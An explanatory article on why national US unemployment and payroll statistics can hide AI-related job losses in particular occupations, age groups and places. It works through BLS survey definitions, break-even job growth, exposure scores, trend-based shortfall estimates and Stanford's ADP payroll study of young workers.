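# Job losses from AI in particular occupations and places: how to measure them and why national statistics can hide them

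## What do the headline employment figures count?

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) for work they once paid people to do, such as drafting text, answering customers, writing software and processing claims. When a job disappears because the employer no longer needs a person to do the work, economists call the loss displacement. Economists disagree about how many jobs AI has displaced so far. The national unemployment rate and the monthly count of jobs, which most people look at first, cannot show the number alone because governments designed them to track a whole economy rather than one kind of worker.

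The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes payroll employment and the unemployment rate every month. The two numbers come from separate surveys, with different respondents and different rules about who counts, so they can seem to conflict. In the release of 4 December 2026, which covers November, payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs (J News Network, *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports*, 2026), when forecasters had expected a gain of roughly 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell, from 4.1% to 4.0%. The unrounded rate, 4.03%, was the lowest since January 2025 (Berger, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, 2026).

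### Two surveys

The unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), usually called the household survey. The Census Bureau runs it for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), with a sample of about 60,000 households a month. According to a technical note in the BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026), the release for October, interviewers ask about one week, generally the one containing the 12th of the month, and the BLS puts everyone aged 16 or over into one of three groups. People count as employed if they did any paid work that week, worked in their own business, or worked at least 15 unpaid hours in a family business. People away from their jobs because of illness, holiday or a strike also count. People are unemployed if they had no work, were available for it, and had actively looked for it in the previous four weeks, although those on temporary layoff who expect to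 return need not have looked. The employed and the unemployed together make up the labour force, and everyone else is outside it.

Under these rules, people can count as unemployed without claiming unemployment benefit or having lost a job. Of the 7.1 million unemployed people in October, 3.2 million had lost a job or finished a temporary one. Another 2.3 million were returning to the labour force, 0.8 million were looking for a first job and 0.8 million had quit.

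The unemployment count also excludes many people who want work. In October 6.0 million Americans wanted a job but had not looked in the previous four weeks or could not start one. Some 448,000 of them were "discouraged workers", who had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them. If the Bureau had counted all 6.0 million as unemployed, and so as part of the labour force, October's rate would have been about 7.4% instead of 4.1%. A further 4.8 million people wanted full-time work but had only part-time work, and the Bureau counted them as employed.

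The count of jobs comes from the Current Employment Statistics survey, or payroll survey, which collects data from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. Their roughly 622,000 worksites hold about 26% of all payroll jobs outside farming. The Bureau counts jobs, not people, so a nurse on two hospitals' payrolls counts twice. The survey excludes farm workers, staff in private homes, and self-employed people whose businesses are unincorporated. It does not record whether someone who leaves a payroll found another job, began looking for one, or retired.

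A reported monthly loss of 6,000 payroll jobs means very little, because a change has to reach about 122,000 before the Bureau of Labor Statistics regards it as statistically significant. For employment in the much smaller household survey, the threshold is about 650,000. The economist Dean Baker explains in *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report* (2026) that each monthly payroll change is the difference between two estimates of about 160 million workers, and the error depends on the size of those totals, not on the size of the change. When growth is slow, the error is much larger than the change. The Bureau also revises its figures as more employers report. It first put September's gain at 29,000, raised it to 60,000 a month later, and cut it to 3,000 in December.

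### How the rate can fall when people stop looking

The formula is short:

unemployment rate = 100 × unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed)

The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which includes both employed and unemployed people. When unemployed people stop looking for work, they are no longer counted in either number. Removing them shrinks the number of unemployed people by a larger proportion than the labour force, so the rate falls.

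| | Employed | Unemployed | Outside the labour force | Unemployment rate | Employed share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 950 | 50 | 600 | 5.0% | 59.4% |
| Twenty jobseekers stop looking | 950 | 30 | 620 | 3.1% | 59.4% |
| Ten workers then lose their jobs and start looking | 940 | 40 | 620 | 4.1% | 58.8% |

By the last row, the town has ten fewer people in work than at the start, but its unemployment rate is lower. The Bureau's employment-population ratio, the employed share of all adults, reflects the job losses better because its denominator still includes people who stop looking for work.

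Something similar happened nationally in November. *‘Welcome to the new zero’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Ariane Curtis of the consultancy Capital Economics, who noted that the labour force shrank by 178,000 while employment in the household survey rose by 22,000. Unemployment therefore fell by 200,000. The 22,000 extra workers alone would have lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.01 percentage points; the smaller labour force accounts for the other 0.10.

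Commentators drew opposite conclusions from this. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, wrote that the rate had fallen for the wrong reason, since workers had dropped out. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, called the same report "awesomely strong" because he thought nearly everyone who wants a job has one. The totals cannot be used to tell who is right, because they change in the same way whether a jobseeker gives up or a 66-year-old retires and a jobseeker takes the vacant post. In both cases, unemployment falls by one and the group outside the labour force grows by one. Berger advises looking at several months together instead of trying to explain single months, which seems right given the error margins.

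Comparisons across a year can also be misleading, because each January the Bureau adopts new population estimates from the Census Bureau without revising earlier months. Rainey reported that the labour force had shrunk by a million over the year, and the published levels do show that. But the levels for November 2025 and November 2026 are based on different population estimates. Using an experimental Bureau series that removes the break, Berger finds that the labour force grew by 337,000, which is still a sharp slowdown from growth of more than a million the year before.

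### Break-even job growth

The slowdown changes what a good or bad month for payrolls looks like. Break-even job growth is the number of jobs an economy must add each month to keep its unemployment rate steady, and it depends on how many people join the labour force. In October the US population aged 16 and over, excluding the military and people in institutions, grew by 128,000. If 61.9% of those people entered the labour force, the national average, and 4.1% of the entrants were unemployed, employment had to rise by about 76,000 to keep the rate steady. But participation, the share of adults in the labour force, fell from 62.1% in January to 61.8% in November, or about 0.03 points a month. In a population of 276 million, that removes about 80,000 people from the labour force each month, enough to offset the 76,000 jobs needed. This estimate is crude because it uses rounded rates and participation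 fluctuated during the year, but it shows how break-even job growth can be close to zero in a large economy.

Estimates of break-even job growth have fallen sharply. Researchers at the Dallas Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, put it at about 250,000 jobs a month at its 2023 peak, roughly 10,000 by July 2025, and an average of minus 3,000 from August to December 2025. Researchers at the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors put it below 10,000 and said that months with losses as large as 100,000 would not be unusual in 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Friday’s jobs report is better than it looks*. Lichtenberg cites higher estimates of about 20,000 from Bank of America's research arm and, as of August, about 50,000 from Oxford Economics.

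The main cause is migration. Edelberg, Veuger and Watson estimated in *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows in 2025 and 2026* (2026) that between 10,000 and 295,000 more people left the United States than entered it in 2025. The December edition of the same study, AEI's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026), projects a net outflow of 340,000 to 890,000 people for 2026. The ageing of the workforce also contributes.

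The past year fits a low break-even rate of job growth. In the monthly figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), payrolls fell in four months between December 2025 and November 2026 and rose by an average of only about 63,000 a month. Over the same period, unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0%. Job growth that would have signalled trouble in 2023 is now ordinary, so weak payroll numbers are poor evidence either way about whether AI is destroying jobs. If few new people are looking for work, employers can cut a fair number of jobs before the unemployment rate moves.

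### Occupations, sectors and flows

The monthly payroll figures are grouped by sector, the kind of business an employer is in, but AI affects occupations, the kind of work a person does. The payroll survey counts a translator at a hospital under health care, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies each worksite by its main activity. A translator who does the same work at a translation agency is counted under professional, scientific and technical services. One who works for herself is not counted at all unless she has incorporated her business.

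Suppose a town has twenty translators, of whom four work for the hospital, six work for an agency and ten are self-employed. Half of each group lose their work to software, and in the same month the hospital hires five nurses. Health care employment rises by three, professional services employment falls by three, and total payroll employment does not change, even though ten translators have lost their work. Unlike the payroll count, the household survey records occupations and includes the self-employed, but its sample contains very few people in any one small occupation.

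A total can hide a loss in a second way. Employment is a stock, the number of people in work on a given date. Hires and separations are flows, the numbers of people who start jobs and who leave them for any reason during a period. Statisticians usually express these flows as shares of employment, called the hiring rate and the separation rate. An agency with 100 translators that loses 3% of them each month to retirement and better offers, and replaces them all, has a constant stock. If it stops hiring and people keep leaving at the same rate, about 69 translators remain after a year, without any dismissals. The loss falls on people who would otherwise have been hired, many of them young, and it does not appear in layoff notices.

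Each figure in the monthly report is also a net change, jobs gained minus jobs lost. In November transportation and warehousing lost 13,000 jobs on net. Within that sector, couriers and messengers lost 22,000, so the rest of the sector must have gained about 9,000. The 22,000 is itself a net figure, so the gross losses, meaning all the jobs that ended, are unknown but at least that large.

Stocks and flows also explain a figure that circulated as bad news in December. People out of work for 27 weeks or more made up 28.0% of the unemployed, the highest share since December 2021. Berger points out that almost all of the past year's fall in unemployment came among people who had been looking for 14 weeks or less, while the number looking for longer barely changed. The long-term share therefore rose because total unemployment fell. Berger takes this as a sign of an improving market, which is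 true for the total, but the improvement has so far done little for the people who have been out of work longest. Somebody whose occupation is disappearing could easily be among them.

### What AI exposure means, and the claim at issue

Most researchers looking for AI's effect in employment data rank occupations by AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, or is already seen doing. Suppose a translator's job consists of ten tasks, such as producing a first draft, checking terminology, agreeing terms with a client and swearing to the accuracy of a court document. If AI can do or speed up seven of them, a simple score would be 0.7, though researchers calculate real scores in different ways. Studies often sort occupations by score into five equal groups, or exposure quintiles, with the fifth the most exposed. A high score does not show that any translator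 has lost a job. AI might let a translator finish twice as many documents, and whether she then has more work or less depends on how many more documents her clients order at the new price.

AI may have removed a large part of the work in particular occupations, age groups and places without causing mass unemployment. Unemployment was low in November, at 4.0% nationally, and Baker puts it at 2.4% among college graduates, who do much of the office work that AI can assist with. He judges that AI's effect is still largely invisible in the jobs data. Film employment fell 4.9% over the year and publishing employment fell 1.6%, but he notes that mergers have been cutting jobs in both. Professional, scientific and technical services, where one might expect AI to reduce employment, gained 103,600 jobs.

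His exception is insurance, which he regards as the one major sector with a plausible case for substantial losses. It lost 77,200 jobs over the year, or 2.6%. Even if all 77,200 people were still looking for work, they would add less than 0.05 percentage points to the national unemployment rate, which the Bureau publishes to one decimal place. The figure is also a net change for the whole sector, combining claims clerks with actuaries and software staff. It doesn't show which of them left, where they live, or whether their employers would have kept them on without AI.

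## How can an occupation shrink while national unemployment stays flat?

The 77,200 jobs that insurers shed could add only a little to the unemployment rate, because insurance employs a small part of the labour force and most people who lose a job eventually leave unemployment. Both points hold for any occupation, and a short formula combines them.

### The arithmetic

Let s be the occupation's share of the labour force and d the share of its jobs that disappear. The people who lose their work then make up a fraction s × d of the labour force. A share r of them find other jobs. A share x retire, go back to college or give up looking, and so leave the labour force. The rest are unemployed, which gives:

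rise in the unemployment rate ≈ s × d × (1 − r − x)

If half the jobs disappeared in an occupation with 2% of the US labour force (about 3.4 million people), about 1.7 million people would lose their jobs. If 70% of them found other jobs and 10% left the labour force, about 340,000 would remain unemployed, and the national unemployment rate would rise by 0.2 percentage points. If all 1.7 million stayed unemployed, the rate would rise by one percentage point.

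The formula is approximate because people who leave the labour force also shrink the denominator of the unemployment rate. If the rate starts at u, the exact new rate is (u + s × d × (1 − r − x)) ÷ (1 − s × d × x). If the rate in the example starts at 4%, it rises by 0.204 percentage points instead of 0.2, so the approximation is good enough for most purposes.

A 0.2-point rise in the national unemployment rate is hard to notice, though a full point would stand out. The BLS release for May 2025, published in the Jefferson County Post as *Payroll employment increases by 139,000 in May; unemployment rate unchanged at 4.2%*, put the rate between 4.0% and 4.2% in every month since May 2024. In November 2026 the rate fell by 0.1 points in a single month. An occupation could therefore lose 1.7 million jobs and move the national rate by no more than the 0.2-point range of a quiet year.

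The value of r should include only displaced workers whose new jobs add to total employment, either because an employer created the post or because it would otherwise have stayed empty. If a displaced clerk takes a vacancy that another jobseeker would have filled, that jobseeker stays unemployed, and national unemployment is as high as if the clerk had found nothing. Surveys that follow displaced workers and ask whether they found a job will therefore overstate r, especially when vacancies are scarce.

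The effect on the unemployment rate also depends on how quickly employers cut the jobs. The example treats the loss as a single event, but employers usually spread cuts to an occupation over years. If the 1.7 million jobs disappeared evenly over five years, about 28,500 people would lose their jobs each month. If they took an average of five months to find new work, about 142,000 would be unemployed at any one time, or 0.08% of the labour force. An occupation can therefore lose half its jobs slowly while adding less than a tenth of a percentage point to the unemployment rate throughout.

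### The 18 occupations on the BLS list

Each year the BLS publishes an article on how it expects employment to change over the next decade. The November 2024 edition, *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2023–33* (Colato, Ice and Laycock, 2024), singled out 18 occupations that the BLS expected AI to affect. Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show* names them all. Seven are office jobs: customer service representatives, procurement clerks, credit clerks and four kinds of secretary. Six are in sales, including insurance agents, sales engineers and models. The other five are paralegals, graphic designers, technical writers, broadcast announcers, and interpreters and translators.

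The employment figures for these occupations come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey, in which the BLS and state agencies ask a sample of about 1.1 million workplaces what kinds of workers they employ. The survey leaves out the self-employed, and year-to-year comparisons are rough because each estimate pools three years of responses.

From May 2024 to May 2025, employment in the 18 occupations, which have about 10 million jobs, fell by 0.2% while employment in all occupations grew by 0.8%, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses in roles exposed to AI*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Without medical secretaries, employment in the other 17 fell by 1.6%, declining for the second year running. Customer service representatives lost the most jobs, 130,180 or 4.8%. Secretaries outside law, medicine and executive offices lost 31,030 jobs,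 and sales representatives for non-technical goods lost 28,670.

The customer service loss could have added at most 0.08 percentage points to the national unemployment rate. This upper limit sets r and x to zero, which assumes that every lost job left one person looking for work a year later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National employment and wage data from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* lists 2,725,930 customer service jobs in May 2024. With 7.2 million people unemployed at a rate of 4.2%, the labour force was about 171 million, so s is 1.6%. Multiplying s by d, which is 4.8%, gives 0.08 points. With 70% re-employed and 10% out of the labour force, the increase is 0.015 points, too small to show up in the published rate. On those assumptions, employers would have to cut about 860,000 customer service jobs, about a third of the occupation, to raise the national rate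 by 0.1 points.

Small occupations have almost no effect on the national unemployment rate. Employment of credit authorisers, checkers and clerks had the steepest fall on the list, dropping 26.2% between May 2022, the last reading before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and May 2025. But only 11,960 people held such jobs in May 2024. If all of them had become unemployed on the same day, the national rate would have risen by 0.007 percentage points.

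### How far to trust the list

Colato and colleagues described their examples as cases in which it was reasonable to expect AI to have an effect, and wrote that the examples "should not be considered exhaustive or definitive". They chose the occupations for a forecast before the May 2025 figures existed, so those figures could not have influenced the choice. But this doesn't separate the effect of AI from other causes, because office work was already shrinking before 2022, and the BLS attributes part of that decline to older tools such as automated phone systems.

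The list also omits occupations with larger percentage losses, such as computer programmers, whose numbers fell by 16% in the year to May 2025, as the next table shows. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics repeated the warning word for word with a longer list of examples, adding tutors, animators, medical transcriptionists and insurance claims adjusters, among others. But the number of claims adjusters had grown by about 19,000, or 6.3%, in the year to May 2025.

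*Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, released by the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2026, gives a more systematic ranking by combining five existing measures. Three score what AI could do in theory, and two use records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. The bureau ranked 831 occupations on each measure, took the median rank within each type of measure, and sorted the occupations into four categories from low to very high. As with any exposure score, a high category is not a forecast of job losses, and the theoretical scores are based on AI no better than that of mid-2023.

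The BLS's projections are a poor guide to unemployment for another reason. Its economists assume full employment in the final year of each projection, so that they can study the mix of jobs without predicting recessions. In terms of the formula, they assume that workers who lose jobs in a shrinking occupation find other jobs or leave the labour force, with only the ordinary number still looking for work. They also assume that technology changes employment at its historical pace, and say that their methods are not designed for rapid change.

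Customer service job losses already test that second assumption. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) report *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projects a loss of 153,700 customer service jobs over ten years. The survey recorded a loss of 130,180 in one year. The projections use a broader count that includes the self-employed, but that count fell by a similar amount, from 2,814,000 jobs in 2024 to the 2,666,000 that the BLS's *Occupations with the largest job declines* gives for 2025. By that measure, nearly all of the loss projected for the decade occurred in the first year, and the BLS now projects a further 5.3% fall by 2035.

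### Growth elsewhere in the same group

National employment rose by about 1.3 million jobs between May 2024 and May 2025, ten times the number of customer service jobs lost. A much smaller total can also hide a decline.

Growth in medical secretaries hid most of the job losses in the other 17 occupations on the list of 18. Employment across all 18, about 10 million jobs, fell by 0.2%, or roughly 20,000 jobs. Employment in the other 17, a little over 9 million jobs, fell by 1.6%, or roughly 145,000. Medical secretaries must therefore have gained about 125,000 jobs, around 15% in a year, in an occupation that the BLS expected to add 35,300 over ten years. The Daily Herald links the growth to the boom in health care, but hiring alone seems unlikely to explain so large a jump. Some employers may have reclassified general secretaries as medical secretaries. If so, part of the fall in general secretaries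 is a change of label, and the 1.6% figure overstates the loss in the other 17 occupations.

Gains also partly offset losses within the group of 17 occupations. Customer service representatives, general secretaries and non-technical sales representatives together lost 190,000 jobs, more than the group's total loss. The other 14 occupations must therefore have gained about 45,000 jobs on balance, even though some of them shrank.

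Software work is a clearer example because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes both the group total and its parts. The May 2025 figures are from its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

| Occupation | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change | Change, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 109,870 | 92,230 | −17,640 | −16.1 |
| Web developers | 78,860 | 70,190 | −8,670 | −11.0 |
| Software testers | 199,800 | 186,740 | −13,060 | −6.5 |
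| Web and interface designers | 111,400 | 113,330 | +1,930 | +1.7 |
| Software developers | 1,654,440 | 1,687,890 | +33,450 | +2.0 |
| Whole group | 2,154,370 | 2,150,380 | −3,990 | −0.2 |

Employment in the group as a whole barely changed, but three of its five occupations lost 39,370 jobs between them. Some of the people who held those jobs may have become software developers, perhaps by keeping the same job under a new title, since employers do not draw a firm line between a programmer and a developer. Others may have left the field while employers hired different people as developers. The totals are the same in both cases, although only the people who left the field lost anything.

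### Losses that leave few people unemployed

A worker who finds another job counts as employed whatever the new job pays. In May 2025, customer service representatives earned $46,590 a year on average, and fast food and counter workers earned $32,150. Someone who moves from the first job to the second at average pay loses 31% of her income, but the unemployment rate is the same as if she had never moved.

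The loss would barely change average pay either. If all 130,180 people had made that move, it would have cost them about $1.9 billion a year, or $12 for each job in the country. The national mean rose by $1,850 over the same year. Earnings losses after displacement can last for many years, but researchers have to follow the same people from job to job to see them.

The unemployment rate reflects even less of a job loss when the displaced workers leave the labour force. The next table uses the earlier example of an occupation that has 2% of the labour force and loses half its jobs. It compares the unemployment rate with the employed share of all adults, assuming a starting unemployment rate of 4.0% and a starting participation rate of 61.8%.

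| What the displaced workers do | Rise in unemployment rate, points | Fall in employed share of adults, points |
|---|---|---|
| 70% find work, 10% leave the labour force | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 70% find work, 30% leave the labour force | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 40% find work, 50% leave the labour force | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Nobody finds work or leaves the labour force | 1.00 | 0.62 |

When 70% of displaced workers find work, the employed share of adults falls by the same amount whether the rest keep looking or give up. The unemployment rate rises by 0.2 points if most of the rest keep looking and by almost nothing if they all give up. If only 40% find work and 50% leave the labor force, employment falls by twice as much as in the first row, yet unemployment rises by less. Judging by the unemployment rate alone would therefore put these outcomes in the wrong order. The employed share gives the right order,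 but it also changes by only a fraction of a point, and it falls anyway as the population ages.

Employers can also cut jobs without displacing anyone, by no longer hiring, as the translation agency did. All 130,180 customer service jobs could in principle have disappeared this way. A school leaver who would have taken one of them might work in a shop instead and count as employed, or stay in education without looking for work and count as outside the labour force. She adds to unemployment only if she keeps looking for work, and the household survey then records her as a new entrant, with no link to a call centre.

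Job advertisements give some evidence that this is happening. Goldman Sachs economists quoted in the Daily Herald found in May 2026 that openings had fallen below their pre-pandemic level in occupations where AI can substitute for workers. Openings fell more gradually in occupations where AI assists workers or can do little of the work. This comparison doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because an occupation exposed to AI can also be exposed to higher interest rates. Advertisements also don't correspond one-to-one with jobs. Payroll records of young workers are a more direct test of whether employers are hiring fewer beginners.

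### Loss against a trend

When employers leave posts unfilled, an occupation can also fall short of its earlier trend without shrinking. If it had been growing by 10,000 jobs a year and then stops growing, after one year it has 10,000 fewer jobs than the trend would have produced. Whether to call that a loss depends on whether the trend would have continued.

The largest recent estimate of this kind comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, which the Burning Glass Institute published in November 2026 with RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. It estimates that there were about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if they had kept to their 2005–19 growth path. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs, according to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing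 jobs*. The report's researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". They caution that AI may not account for the whole gap, because higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic-era hiring burst probably contributed.

The 700,000 is a count of jobs that existed in April 2023 and have since gone, net of new ones. The 1.5 million also includes jobs that never existed. Other reasonable baselines give other answers:

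| Baseline | White-collar jobs expected | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The level of April 2023 | 32.6 million | 0.7 million |
| The 2005–19 path, with growth 0.25 points a year slower since 2019 | 32.8 million | 0.9 million |
| The 2005–19 path | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| Growth since April 2023 at the same rate as all other jobs | 33.8 million | 1.9 million |

The last row uses total payrolls of about 160 million, so jobs outside white-collar work grew by about 3.6% over the period. That rate is probably too demanding a benchmark for office work, because much of the growth came from health care, which few people expect office work to match. If April 2023 was close to the peak of the hiring boom, some of the decline in the first row would be a return to normal.

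The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the assumed trend. The second row's trend is a quarter of a point a year slower, which lowers the projected path by about 0.6 million jobs over seven years. A trend about 0.65 points a year slower would remove the entire shortfall.

Employment growth would probably slow somewhat even without AI. Total US employment, including the self-employed, grew by 13.0% from 2014 to 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of 3.1% from 2024 to 2034, mainly because the population is ageing and growing more slowly. Lower immigration has also slowed employment growth since 2025. Extending the 2005–19 trend would therefore overstate the supply of new workers.

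Estimates of job losses relative to a past trend depend heavily on the years used to calculate it, as the BLS's totals for all occupations show. From 2005 to 2019, employment grew by about 0.76% a year. Extending that rate to 2024 gives 169.1 million jobs, 0.9 million below the actual figure of 170.0 million. From 2010 to 2019, starting near the bottom of the slump that followed the 2008 financial crisis, employment grew by about 1.53% a year. Extending that rate gives 175.7 million jobs, 5.7 million above the actual figure. By using 2005–19, the Burning Glass researchers avoided the mistake of starting from a trough and included a full recession and recovery. For total employment, a window like that gives the more modest estimate of job losses.

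If each of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs had left one person unemployed, the unemployment rate would be up to 0.9 points higher than otherwise. That is possible, since nobody can observe what the rate would have been, but it fits badly with a rate of 4.0% in November 2026. More probably, many of the people who would have held those jobs have taken some of the 4.4 million jobs that the rest of the economy added, perhaps for less pay. Others have retired or are still studying. Some of the workers included in the projection from the 2005–19 path never joined the American labour force, so that part of the shortfall does not represent anyone in the United States who lost a job or failed to get one.

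## What do payroll records show about young workers in exposed occupations?

The Burning Glass estimate compares white-collar jobs with their own past, so it depends on which years the researchers chose. Payroll records let researchers instead compare people of the same age who work in different occupations during the same months. A payroll lists each employee's job and base pay. With enough payrolls, researchers can follow a group as narrow as customer service staff aged 22 to 25, which is too small for a household survey to track from month to month.

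Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), three Stanford economists, studied young workers in exposed occupations using records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms employing more than 26 million people. Their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, extends to June 2026 a study they first released in August 2025. The title refers to the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas, because the economists think these young workers may be among the first people whose employment AI affects.

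### The records and the comparison

The authors kept only firms with payroll records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which statisticians call a balanced panel. This stops the job count from rising because ADP signed up a new client, but it leaves out firms that opened, closed or changed payroll provider. The authors counted between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees under 70 at these firms each month.

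ADP matches each of its more than 7,000 standard job titles to an occupation in the government's classification. The authors gave each occupation an exposure score from Eloundou and colleagues, who published GPT-4's ratings in 2024 of how far language models could take over or speed up particular tasks. They then divided the occupations into fifths by exposure. The top fifth includes accountants, receptionists, software developers and customer service representatives, and the bottom fifth includes cleaners, warehouse labourers and home health aides.

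The fifths have similar numbers of occupations but different numbers of workers. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the main results every month, the most exposed fifth had 38.3% of the sample's employment in November 2022 and the least exposed had 6.4%. Workers aged 22–25 made up 7.4% of the sample's total employment.

Compared with the American workforce, the sample has too many large firms and manufacturers, and too few shops and restaurants. Its employment grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' payroll count grew by 3.1%. The authors suggest this is because firms that survive for more than five years tend to grow faster than average. Differences between groups within the sample are therefore more informative than the growth of any one group.

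Job titles are also missing for about 30% of the workers. Where possible, the authors filled the gap with the same person's most recent title or, failing that, the next one. With this step, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12%. When they dropped workers without a title instead, it fell by 8%. The authors conclude that this choice does not account for their findings, since employment fell either way, but the fall is a third smaller without the filled-in titles.

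### How the authors get to 19%

For workers of all ages combined, the authors found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. ADP's chief economist, Richardson, reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.1% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 1.1% higher in the least exposed.

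Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there were about 89 at the end. If those occupations had grown as fast as the others, there would have been about 110, so employment was about 19% lower than it would have been at that rate of growth.

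Yet total employment of 22–25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%. The next table shows why, starting from 100 young workers, 57 of them in the two most exposed fifths of occupations.

| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57 | 50.7 | −6.3 |
| Three less exposed fifths | 43 | 47.3 | +4.3 |
| All occupations | 100 | 98.0 | −2.0 |

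Losses in exposed occupations lowered the age group's employment by about 6 percentage points, and growth in other occupations raised it by about 4, for a net fall of about 2% (1.9% using the authors' unrounded figures). The effect on the whole sample is smaller. The dashboard's sample, which comes from almost the same data, had 4.6 million workers in November 2022. Based on these percentages, about 194,000 of them were young people in exposed occupations. Their number fell by about 21,000, but it would have had to grow by 19,000 to keep pace. The gap of about 41,000 jobs is 0.9% of the sample's employment, and the sample grew by 6%.

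The 19% shortfall is large partly because its benchmark assumes that exposed occupations would have grown by 10%, as less exposed ones did. But some young people may have taken less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones. If a graduate who would have become a junior accountant becomes a home health aide, exposed employment is one lower and less exposed employment is one higher, so one changed career widens the gap twice. Measured against the whole age group, which shrank by 1.9%, the shortfall in exposed occupations is about 9%. Neither benchmark measures what employment in those occupations would have been without AI.

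The gap depends strongly on age. The authors also compared employment changes by occupation in a smaller panel of firms with records back to 2018. The next table gives the difference between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Age | Most exposed minus least exposed, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | 3.3 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | 3.0 |
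| 35–40 | +0.1 | 3.1 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 3.2 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | 2.9 |

Only the gap for the youngest group is clearly larger than chance would produce. Employment in that group still rose in about 30% of the most exposed occupations, compared with about 60% of the least exposed.

### Whether the gap is still growing

Earlier versions of the study had headline figures of 13%, with data to July 2025, and 16%, with data to September 2025. Those figures came from a statistical model that compared occupations within the same firm, so they can't be compared directly with the 19%, which is the simple ratio above. By that ratio, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later.

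The within-firm estimates have become less stable since the authors improved how they match and fill in job titles. In the first version, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by about 10% in the next fifth. Applying the same rules to the new data gives falls of about 5%, which could be chance, and about 12%, respectively. The simple gap has widened, but the estimate that accounts for each firm's overall growth has weakened for the most exposed occupations, where one would expect the largest effect.

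The dashboard's October 2026 update suggests that the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations has lately been growing more slowly. Since November 2022, employment of women aged 22–25 has shrunk by 4.5% a year in the most exposed fifth and grown by 1.3% a year in the least exposed, a difference of 5.8 points. Over the past year the difference narrowed to 1.8 points because their employment in the least exposed fifth began to fall too, by 3.6%. For young men the difference narrowed from 5.2 points a year to 4.2.

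In the dashboard's sample, 43.8% of women work in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 32.4% of men. The lab attributes most of the difference between young men and women to the occupations they work in.

The losses also vary by place. Employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. It fell by about 19% in the states where people use Anthropic's Claude most relative to the size of the workforce, and fell least in the states where they use it least. We would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, but heavy use of Claude probably goes together with a large technology sector, and technology firms had other reasons to cut back after the pandemic.

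### Hires and departures

To find out whether young workers were leaving or not being hired, the authors counted a hire whenever someone appeared on a firm's payroll who had not been on it the month before, and a separation whenever someone disappeared from it. They divided each twelve-month total by the group's size at the start.

Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have fallen for every age group, in both exposed and unexposed occupations. Among young workers, the drop in the separation rate was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. If employers had been dismissing young workers because of AI, it should have fallen less in the most exposed occupations, or risen. The two groups' hiring rates, however, diverged.

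Modest cuts in hiring can quickly shrink the number of young workers at a firm, because workers keep aging out of the group. Suppose a firm has 100 analysts aged 22–25. Each year 35 of every 100 resign or turn 26, and the firm hires 35 to replace them. If it cuts hiring to 31 a year and dismisses nobody, it will have 96 analysts in that age group after one year.

| | Hires | Resign or turn 26 | Analysts aged 22–25 at year's end | Hiring rate |
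|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 35 | 35 | 100 | 35% |
| Year 1 | 31 | 35 | 96 | 31% |
| Year 2 | 31 | 34 | 93 | 32% |
| Year 3 | 31 | 33 | 92 | 33% |
| Eventually | 31 | 31 | 89 | 35% |

Hiring four fewer people a year eventually leaves the group 11% smaller, about the same as the fall in the ADP sample. The researchers also checked whether more people were ageing out of the group or switching to less exposed occupations, and found that neither had changed much.

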